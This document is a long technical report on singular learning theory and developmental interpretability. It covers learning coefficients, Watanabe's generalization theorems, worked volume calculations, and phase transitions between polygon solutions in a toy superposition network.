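# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: do they connect circuits to the statistics of generalization?

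## Two ways of explaining a trained network

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Developmental interpretability is a research programme, begun in 2023, that uses quantities from SLT to track when a network's internal structure forms during training. Its supporters hope to connect the study of what particular networks compute internally with the statistical study of why learning from examples works, which have developed mostly separately.

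A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

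The training loss is a stand-in for the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution the examples came from. Researchers don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate the population loss on examples held back from training. A network generalizes well when it does about as well on those examples as on the ones it trained on.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that experimenters can record every parameter at every step of this procedure. In their view, the difficulty is the complexity of what all those steps produce together.

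### Many fits, few good ones

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels with random ones that had no relation to the images. Networks fitted the random labels perfectly, under the same training settings used for the true labels. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, the same rate as guessing among ten classes. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels did well on both the training images and new ones.

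This rules out the textbook explanation of why learning works. Classical statistical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and error on new data by the learner's capacity, roughly the range of labellings it can fit. A network that can fit random labels has so much capacity that the bound is uninformative. Counting only the functions that training can reach does not help, because that set is not small either. The same training procedure also reached perfect fits that were worthless on new images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* and add a second finding from the same experiments. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual methods for restraining a network, such as weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, accuracy on new images fell only slightly.

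Suppose we hold back 10,000 of the photographs from training. With ten possible labels for each, there are 10^10,000 ways to label them. In principle, a network could fit the remaining photographs perfectly and produce any of these labelings, which on average get a tenth of the images right. Yet training on real labels finds a fit that gets most of them right. This report uses "solution" for a setting of the parameters that fits the training data, together with the nearby settings that behave almost the same. The puzzle is what selects the solution and why the selected one predicts well.

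A popular answer is that training favours simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems link good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas this answer appeals to the simplicity of a single function, and they know of no theorem that links that to good prediction.

### The circuit account

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network by taking it apart. Recent work has mostly studied transformers, the architecture behind present-day chat assistants. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer adds something to those vectors. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's vector. The other main component,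 the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

A circuit is a set of such components, with the quantities they compute and pass on, that carries out an identifiable computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph.

The best-known example is the induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a text contains the name "Zofia Brandt" and, some pages later, "Zofia" again. An induction head raises the probability that "Brandt" comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the previous token into each token's vector, so the vector for "Brandt" records that "Zofia" came before it. At the second "Zofia", the induction head uses this information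 to attend to "Brandt" and makes the model more likely to predict it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the mechanism cannot be a stored table of common phrases.

The standard way to check whether a network relies on such a head is ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring how much the predictions change. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations in a study of 34 transformers. In the small ones, ablating induction heads greatly reduced how much earlier text helped the model predict later text. For large models, their evidence is mostly correlational. They also found that induction heads form in a short stretch early in training, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve.

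This kind of explanation is satisfying, but it has limits even as a description of mechanisms. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may be one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour, that the analysis scales poorly, and that a correct diagram does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, add that researchers assemble circuits by hand, for one task and one moment of training at a time, and that the result depends on what they substitute for the ablated output. More fundamentally, even a perfect diagram of the induction head would not explain why it formed during training, or how fast errors on new text fall as the amount of data grows.

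### The statistical account

A Bayesian statistician assigns probabilities to all settings of the parameters instead of picking one. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she thinks before seeing data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. For a network with parameters w, prior φ(w) and average loss Lₙ(w) on n examples, the posterior at w is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)). The probability of a whole region of parameters therefore depends on how low the loss is there and how large the region is. A large region can hold more probability than a small one that fits the data equally well. SLT makes this notion of size precise with the learning coefficient.

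The theory uses two more standard tools, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Fisher information. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, and it is zero only when the two agree. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the network's predictions equals the population loss minus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. At an exact fit, it is also the curvature of the KL divergence.

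Take a model with two parameters, u and v, whose predictions depend only on their sum, with KL divergence (u+v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Every entry of the 2×2 Fisher matrix is 2. Its eigenvalues, which measure curvature, are 4 in the direction where u and v rise together and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Because one eigenvalue is zero, the matrix has no inverse. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular if either condition fails. This model is singular because it fails both.

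Standard statistics assumes a regular model, which must have an invertible Fisher information matrix. Theorems such as the one that the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best parameter depend on this assumption. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial setting of the weights in ordinary feedforward networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

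Some of this freedom is uninteresting. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. This holds for any solution, so it cannot favour one over another. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, told Filan that freedom that differs between regions of parameter space is the interesting kind, because the difference reflects qualitatively different ways of modelling the data. This idea makes a link to circuits conceivable.

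Murfet himself raised a large caveat. In Bayesian statistics, learning means that the posterior shifts as more data arrive, while in deep learning it means that SGD moves one setting of the parameters along a path. He said that carrying predictions from Bayesian learning over to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step at this point in some rigorous sense".

### One data set, two rules

A small experiment shows what each account leaves out. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as acceptable or unacceptable. Either of two rules would classify the training strings correctly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Each training string satisfied both rules or neither, and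 every network learned to classify such strings almost perfectly. When tested on strings like `)(`, which have equal counts in the wrong order, some networks rejected nearly all of them and others accepted nearly all.

Inspecting one of the nesting networks may well reveal an attention head whose weights, at the end of the string, pick out the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. This helps describe that network, but it doesn't explain why another network, trained on the same strings from a different random start, learned to count instead, or show how likely each outcome is in the next run.

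The statistical account has the opposite problem. In principle it can assign a probability to each of the two regions of parameter space, but someone still has to look inside the network, or test it on new strings, to learn which region corresponds to counting and which to nesting. Ji and colleagues make the similar general point that measurements of geometry are repeatable across every component and checkpoint, but cannot alone show which computation a change in geometry reflects. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and the theory of training to physics, and expect each to need the other.

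### Where the programme came from

Watanabe set out the theory in a 2009 book, which uses algebraic geometry to describe Bayesian learning in singular models. For years, few people besides his students and collaborators worked on it. In a 2020 paper, Murfet and colleagues invited researchers to apply the theory to deep networks. They observed that it had had little influence in the field, although researchers had known for nearly twenty years that neural networks were singular.

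The alignment community took it up next. In July 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published a research agenda as the first post in the sequence *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023). They wanted tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. The induction head was one of their motivating examples because it forms abruptly. They conjectured that most of the abrupt changes seen during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, in which the posterior jumps from one kind of solution to another. They granted that the exact relation between the posterior and a single SGD run was unknown, but argued that the shape of the loss affects both.

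Many researchers then began to use "developmental interpretability" for any study of how a network's insides change over training. In 2025 Hoogland clarified that interpretability over time, in this broad sense, is older than the agenda and does not require SLT. He kept the original name for a method that models SGD as an idealized Bayesian learner, uses SLT to derive predictions and measuring instruments for that learner, and then applies them to networks that SGD has trained. Barez and colleagues likewise list the two as separate orientations. The distinction matters for evidence because a team that watches a circuit form across checkpoints may learn a great deal without testing SLT.

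### Four tests for a bridge

Suppose a circuit appears at step 5,000 of training and a statistical quantity jumps at the same step. The coincidence deserves a closer look, but almost everything in a network changes early in training, and two unrelated measurements can easily move together. Showing that the circuit and statistical explanations are connected requires harder tests, and passing one does not imply passing the rest.

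1. It predicts which solution training selects. Given several solutions with equal training loss, quantities measured at each should tell an experimenter which one will turn up more often over many runs. SLT has an answer of this form for the posterior. That SGD favours the same solutions has some support, but Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call it "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

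2. It yields a generalization error. This means a number, or at least a rate, for the error on new data, from a theorem whose conditions the network comes close to meeting. Calling the selected solution simple does not count, for the reason that Sterkenburg and colleagues give. The number also needs a stated distribution. In the parenthesis task the error on fresh strings of the training kind is close to zero under both rules, and only strings of a kind absent from training separate them.

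3. Its measurements match a mechanism that someone identified independently. If an experimenter uses the geometry of the loss to decide which heads belong to the circuit, the later agreement between geometry and circuit is circular. The circuit has to come from interventions on the network. The match should also hold component by component, because a trend that runs through the whole model would produce agreement everywhere.

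4. It lets an experimenter change the outcome on purpose. Decide in advance which solution to favour, compute from the theory what change to the training data would favour it, retrain, and count how many networks moved. Wang and Murfet tried this on the parenthesis task. An intervention of this sort answers the worry that geometry and mechanism merely share a cause. It is weaker evidence for the theory that suggested it, since the altered data might have worked for some more ordinary reason.

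## The learning coefficient and Watanabe's theorems

To derive an error rate from the shape of the loss, we first need to measure how much of parameter space a solution occupies. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predictions of a network with parameters w, and call w perfect if K(w) = 0. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. Because V(ε) depends on the tolerance, we measure a solution by the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

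In a singular model, the perfect parameters may form a curve, a surface, or several of these crossing one another. One law covers all of these cases, as Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between one and the number of parameters, and the logarithmic factor containing m matters much less than the power of ε. Many papers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), its name in algebraic geometry.

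In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ in terms of bits. When the tolerance for excess loss is small, halving it takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters. A low λ means that many nearby parameters are almost as good as the best one.

### Worked examples

For a single parameter w between −1 and 1, if K = w², then K < ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. In both cases only w = 0 is perfect, but w⁴ has no curvature there, which makes it singular.

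The two-parameter model from the previous section has K = (u+v)². On the square from −1 to 1, the good parameters fill a diagonal strip of area 4√ε − ε. λ is again 1/2, as for a single ordinary parameter, because moving along the strip does not change K.

For K = a²b², imagine a network that multiplies its input by b and then by a, when the right output is always zero. Either weight can be zero, so the perfect parameters form a cross. To find the area where K < ε, write δ = √ε and look at the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. The condition there is ab < δ. If a is below δ, every b qualifies, which contributes an area of δ. If a is above δ, then b must be below δ/a, and integrating δ/a from δ to 1 gives δ log(1/δ). Adding the two pieces and multiplying by four gives

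V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the neighbourhood of the crossing point, where the two arms of the cross widen into each other.

An ordinary bowl, K = a² + b², has the same number of parameters. Its good region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the cross has an area of 0.224 and the disc 0.000314, a ratio of about 700. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the ratio is about 10,000.

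| K | Volume where K < ε | λ | m | Volume at ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (u+v)² | 4√ε − ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0399 |
| a²b² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.224 |
| a² + b² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.000314 |

Direct integration stops working for larger models. Watanabe's method relies on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities. The theorem guarantees new coordinates u in which K becomes a product, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, and the prior times the stretching factor of the coordinate change becomes |u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ · …| times something positive. Then λ is the smallest (hⱼ+1)/(2kⱼ) over all the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together.

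The cross is already a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so each weight gives 1/2. For the bowl, set a = s and b = st. Then K = s²(1+t²), and a small patch of the (s,t) plane corresponds to an area |s| times as large in the original plane. So s has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1+1)/2 = 1. The same method shows that when two functions depend on separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two.

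Lau and colleagues use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent for the volume in a small ball around one solution. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, every point on the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 fits perfectly, but the LLC is 1/4 everywhere on the line w₂ = 0 and 1/2 on the rest of the line w₁ = 0. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of the local ones, here 1/4.

They also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it does not affect the exponent that defines the LLC. Curvature-based measures of flatness lack this property, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change these measures without changing any prediction.

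### Why volume acts as a penalty

Suppose we draw n examples independently from the true distribution. The probability that the model assigns to the whole data set is the likelihood averaged over the prior,

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) dw

and the free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. Relative to a perfect parameter, a parameter w gives the data a probability smaller by a factor of roughly exp(−nK(w)). If K(w) is far above 1/n, that factor is almost zero. If K(w) is well below 1/n, it is close to one. So Zₙ is roughly the likelihood of a perfect parameter times V(1/n), the prior volume within 1/n of perfect. Put ε = 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and average over data sets:

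E[Fₙ] = nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder

S is the entropy of the true distribution, the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach. This sketch ignores random variation in the training loss, which Watanabe's proof accounts for.

The prior spreads a total probability of one over all parameters. If only a thousandth of it falls on parameters that are good enough for n examples, the model gives the data about a thousandth of the probability that a perfect parameter would. As n grows, the standard for "good enough" tightens and this fraction shrinks, at a rate given by λ. The complexity penalty therefore follows from averaging over the prior, with no need to add a separate term for it.

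With 10,000 examples, λ log n is 9.2 for the bowl, and ½ log n − log log n is 2.4 for the cross. Leaving aside the constants, the difference of 6.8 means that a model shaped like the cross assigns the data about 900 times as much probability. Information theorists interpret the free energy as the length of a code for the data, where nS is the unavoidable length and the remaining terms are the extra length needed because the parameters aren't known in advance.

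In a regular model with d parameters, K is shaped like a d-dimensional bowl near its single minimum. The volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The free energy becomes nS + (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds ½ log n for each parameter. In a singular model, λ is lower than d/2 if the prior is positive at an optimal parameter where the curvature has a flat direction. Jeffreys' prior, a common default proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, fails this condition because it vanishes at the singularities. With it, λ is at least d/2.

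### The error on new data

A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. The Bayes generalization error Gₙ is the KL divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, connects it to the free energy in one step. The averaged prediction for the next example is Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so

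E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] − S

The difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n, and the log log term contributes less than that. The result is

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n

Subtracting two approximations doesn't prove the rate, because the bounded remainder could change by more than λ/n from n to n+1. Watanabe's 2022 review derives the same rate directly from how the posterior rescales around the optimal parameters as n grows.

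With 100 parameters, a regular model has an error of about 50/n, while a singular model with λ = 10 has an error of about 10/n. The singular model therefore needs a fifth of the data to reach the same accuracy, a difference that calling it "simple" would not quantify.

By the same equation, the free energy minus nS is the sum of the expected errors at every sample size before n. A model can therefore have the lowest free energy without having the lowest error at n, for example if its error fell quickly at first but another model's error is now lower. Watanabe emphasizes this because people often choose models by free energy when they want accurate predictions.

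### What the theorems require

Hironaka's theorem needs an analytic function, one that equals its own Taylor series near every point. So K must be analytic in the parameters, and the prior must be an analytic function times a smooth positive one. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) gives an example that violates the condition on the prior, with a prior proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²) around the only true parameter. The prior probability close to that parameter falls faster than any power of ε, so no exponent λ describes it, and the error need not shrink like 1/n. ReLU units have a kink, so the general statement doesn't cover ReLU networks, and mathematicians have had to treat them separately.

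The parameters must also lie in a closed, bounded region. To show why, Watanabe considers fitting a·sin(bx) to noisy points when the true function is zero. With no limit on b, the sine wave can fit the noise ever more closely by oscillating faster, so no parameters give a best fit to the training data.

A further condition bounds the noise in the log ratio of the probability that an optimal parameter gives an example to the probability that w gives it. The mean of this log ratio is K(w) when the model can represent the truth. The mean of its square must be at most a constant times its mean, so that random variation shrinks to zero as w approaches an optimum. The condition holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, or if the model is regular at the truth.

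One case that violates it is a fair coin modeled with a probability of heads restricted to at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good approximations of the true probability, 0.5. After n tosses, their log-likelihoods typically differ by about 0.4√n through chance. With 10,000 tosses that is about 40, while log n is only 9.2. This random difference is much larger than the λ log n term, so the free energy follows a different law.

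If the model cannot represent the truth but the noise bound still holds, the error is K(w₀) + λ/n, where w₀ is the best available parameter. More data shrinks only the λ/n term. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) extends the analysis of the free energy to truths that the model cannot represent, and shows how to estimate λ when the truth is unknown. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether the noise bound is a reasonable assumption for real data.

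Finally, the theorems assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample size n goes to infinity. They do not establish how large n must be for the results to be good approximations, and a network with more parameters than examples is far from that limit. Watanabe writes that even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity for a deep network.

Finite-sample results are beginning to appear. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the excess loss, averaged over a version of the posterior that gives the data less weight. With probability at least 1−δ it is at most a constant times

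[λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C] / n

where C does not depend on n. They get this without controlling the size of the whole parameter space, which is what usually makes such bounds useless for large models. The price is an extra factor of log n compared with λ/n, and C can be large. In their example of filling in a matrix from a few noisy entries, they write the matrix as a product of two thinner ones with inner width H. C may then grow like H² times the sum of the matrix's dimensions, times a logarithm, whereas λ is at most H/2 times that sum. Unless the sample is enormous, C can outweigh the λ log n term, and the bound is then no longer mainly about λ.

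### Three different errors

The rate λ/n applies to the Bayesian average, which nobody computes for a large network. If we instead draw one parameter at random from the posterior and predict with it, the expected error, called the Gibbs error, is (λ+ν)/n to leading order, where ν is the singular fluctuation. The log probability of each training example has a variance across the posterior, and half the sum of these variances over the data set has average ν for large n.

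Estimating the mean of a bell curve with known variance 1 shows the difference between Gibbs and Bayes error. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve around the sample mean with variance 1/n. The sample mean differs from the true mean, and a random draw from the posterior differs from the sample mean. Each difference adds 1/(2n) to the draw's expected KL divergence, for a total of 1/n. Averaging the predictions over the posterior gives a slightly wider bell curve, whose expected error is only about 1/(2n). A regular model with d parameters that can represent the truth has λ = ν = d/2, so its Bayes error is d/(2n) and its Gibbs error is d/n. In singular models, λ and ν usually differ.

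Watanabe's 2007 paper also gives the errors on the training data, which are (λ−2ν)/n for the Bayesian average and (λ−ν)/n for a random draw. Subtracting these from the errors on new data leaves a gap of 2ν/n in both cases. So the difference between training and test performance, which many people call generalization, depends on ν, not λ.

In a regular model, the parameter that fits the training data best has an error of about d/(2n), the same as the Bayesian average. In singular models, its error depends on the largest value that a random function takes over the whole set of optimal parameters. The best fit lies near whichever optimal parameter has a neighbourhood that can fit the most noise, so a large set of optimal parameters, which makes λ small, can increase this error. Watanabe cites this as a reason to prefer Bayesian averaging in singular models. A network trained with a finite number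 of SGD steps is neither a posterior sample nor, in general, the best fit. Lau and colleagues expect λ to be useful as a geometric measure outside Bayesian statistics, but say they do not know whether it is still linked to generalization there.

### Where λ is known

Mathematicians have computed λ for several families of models, including some mixtures of bell curves, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models. The most useful case for neural networks is reduced-rank regression, a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. It maps q inputs to p outputs through a hidden layer of width H. If the true map has rank r, then

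λ = ½ · min over s of [ r(p+q−r) + s(p−r) + (q−r−s)(H−r−s) ]

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to the smaller of q and H, minus r. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived the answer in 2005, and this compact form appears in Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*. The term r(p+q−r) is the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank r. The others measure the cost of unused width. With p = q = H = 1 and r = 0, the formula gives 1/2, with s = 0 and s = 1 tied, which agrees with the cross and its m = 2.

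Watanabe's 2007 paper includes a simulation in which the predicted errors equal those from this formula for a 6×6 map of rank three and 500 examples:

| Hidden width | Weights | λ | Predicted error, λ/500 | Simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 13.5 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 48 | 15 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 60 | 16 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 72 | 17 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 |

Doubling the number of weights raises the error by about a quarter, whereas parameter counting predicts that it would double. The theoretical predictions are within about 5% of the simulated values. At widths of one and two, which are too narrow to represent a map of rank three, the simulated errors were 6.2 and 3.0.

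A deep linear network applies several weight matrices in a row, without nonlinearities. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives λ and its multiplicity exactly for any depth and any widths, with or without biases (constants added at each layer). For layers of width three with no biases and a true map of zero, a single matrix has λ = 4.5, half its nine weights. Two matrices have λ = 3.5, and three have λ = 3 despite having three times as many weights as one. Adding more matrices leaves λ at 3. Aoyagi extends the analysis to ReLU networks by dividing the inputs into regions where a fixed set of units is active, so that the network is linear within each region. Because the linear results are exact at any size, Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, could use them to check a numerical estimator on networks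 of up to 100 million parameters.

For nonlinear networks, most of the general results are upper bounds. Nagayasu and Watanabe showed that if a smaller ReLU network can produce the true function, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest such network. Wang and Yang build on this result. For example, if a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output can produce the true function, it has 13 parameters, counting biases, so λ is at most 6.5 even if the network we train has millions. Unused capacity therefore does not raise the bound on the leading-order generalization error, but the theorem requires the true function to be exactly a ReLU network.

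*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds the local learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions such as tanh and swish. The bound is based on a count of terms in the Taylor series of the network's output, starting with the lowest degree and allowing fractions of a term. The count stops when the total degree of the terms reaches the number of input weights on the redundant hidden units, or when the number of terms reaches the number of output weights on those units. Twice the bound is this count plus the rank of the Fisher matrix.

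For two tanh units with one input and one output, and a true output of zero, the Fisher matrix has rank zero and the total degree is limited to 2. The series for tanh contains only odd powers, so its first two terms have degrees 1 and 3. The limit allows the whole first term and a third of the second, which gives a count of 4/3. The upper bound on the learning coefficient is half of this count, 2/3, whereas half the number of parameters is 2. The bound matches the known exact values for a single input, but the true coefficient can be lower with two or more inputs.

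The last family is closer to current practice because it includes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large networks with less compute. Engineers freeze a pretrained weight matrix and train only an update to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768×768 layer, an adapter of width 8 has 12,288 trainable weights, so d/2 is 6,144. If the reduced-rank formula applies, λ is 6,112 when the ideal update has the full rank of 8 and 3,064 when the ideal update is zero. By this measure, the adapter is about half as complex when no update is needed.

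Ferry and colleagues work out when the formula applies. They assume that the update is small enough for the network to respond to it linearly, the output is a single number, and some update reproduces the truth exactly. The effect of an update then depends on the activations entering the layer and on how sensitive the final output is to the activations leaving it. If every nonzero difference between two updates changes the output for some inputs, λ is the reduced-rank value. If the frozen network prevents some of these differences from affecting the output, more updates become indistinguishable from the true one, and the geometry changes.

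In that case the point with the lowest local coefficient may be far from the true update, at a matrix of a different rank that produces the same outputs. The LLC at the true update can then be higher than the λ that determines the Bayes error. In their experiments on small feedforward networks and transformers, the amount that the frozen network hides varied strongly from layer to layer. λ therefore depends on the rest of the network and the data as well as on the weights being trained.

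## How learning moves from one solution to another

The free energy formula of the previous section describes a whole model. To compare two solutions inside one model, we can restrict the average over the prior to a region around each. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, do this for a set of regions that together cover the parameter space. Suppose the best parameter in region A lies in its interior and has population loss L_A and LLC λ_A. If Watanabe's conditions hold inside the region, its local free energy is approximately

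F_A ≈ n·L_A + λ_A log n + c_A

The constant c_A includes the prior's contribution and all terms that grow more slowly than log n. The region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F_A), so the region with the lowest local free energy has most of the probability. Statisticians have long compared whole models this way, and in SLT the same comparison between regions of one model is called internal model selection.

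### A trade between loss and λ

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, but A has λ = 10 and B has λ = 15. Leaving out the constants, B gains 0.01n from its better fit and pays 5 log n for its larger λ. With 1,000 examples the gain is 10 and the cost is 34.5, so A is more probable by a factor of e^24.5, or about 40 billion. With 10,000 examples the gain is 100 and the cost is 46, and B is far ahead. The two balance when

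n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B) = 5 / 0.01 = 500

which gives n ≈ 4,170. Near that point, each new example moves the logarithm of the odds by about 0.009. It takes some 520 examples to go from ten to one for A to ten to one for B. This is a phase transition in Watanabe's sense.

The crossing varies from sample to sample because the posterior depends on the sample, while the formula uses population losses. The difference between the two solutions' total losses fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n. If the difference on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total difference at the crossing fluctuates by about 6.5, enough to move the crossing by around 700 examples either way.

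Some solutions never dominate the posterior. Suppose C has λ = 13 and a loss 0.006 above B's. At n = 4,170, where A and B tie, C's free energy is about 8 higher than theirs, and at every other sample size A or B also has lower free energy than C. If we plot every solution with λ on one axis and loss on the other, only those on the lower-left edge of the convex hull can dominate the posterior. A solution with both higher loss and higher λ than another has higher free energy at every sample size, up to the effect of the constants.

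The posterior also switches to B later than is best for prediction. If B reproduces the truth exactly, then to leading order a Bayesian who used only region A would have an error of 0.01 + 10/n, and one who used only region B would have an error of 15/n. B predicts better once n exceeds 500, but the posterior stays concentrated on A until n is about 4,170, because free energy still includes B's larger errors on the first few hundred examples.

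### Polygons in a toy network

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 18 parameters, small enough to calculate the loss exactly and some of the LLCs by counting. They took the design from a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues on superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. The network compresses six numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the six. Each input has one nonzero entry, at a random position and with a random size between 0 and 1.

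The 2×6 weight matrix gives each of the six features an arrow in the plane. To reconstruct the input, the network multiplies by the same matrix transposed, adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU. Six arrows cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so an active feature interferes with the outputs for others, and negative biases cancel part of this interference. Good solutions spread the arrows evenly, and Chen and colleagues prove that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The network represents all six features in the hexagon, five in the pentagon and four in the square.

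These LLCs are half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so the hexagon has 17 such directions out of 18, and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the ignored arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, so λ = 14/2 = 7. In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth bias is 1/12, the ignored feature's average value. The network then always outputs that average for the ignored feature, which lowers the loss a little but fixes the three parameters that were free.

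| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon should overtake the pentagon when 0.02055n exceeds 1.5 log n plus the difference in the constants. Without the constants, the crossing would be near n = 445. Chen and colleagues assume that the main constant comes from the prior, a bell curve centred on zero. Its penalty for the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases adds 2.75 to the difference, which moves the predicted crossing to 601. They then drew samples from the posterior for ten data sets at each of a range of sizes, and sorted the samples by the number of corners and of positive biases. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

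This is good agreement for an asymptotic formula, but it concerns one transition in one very small model. It is also in some doubt because the paper writes the likelihood with half the squared error but uses the whole squared error as the loss. If the sampler used the half, the formula would put the crossing near 1,300. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the results below 400 examples, where sorting the samples becomes unreliable.

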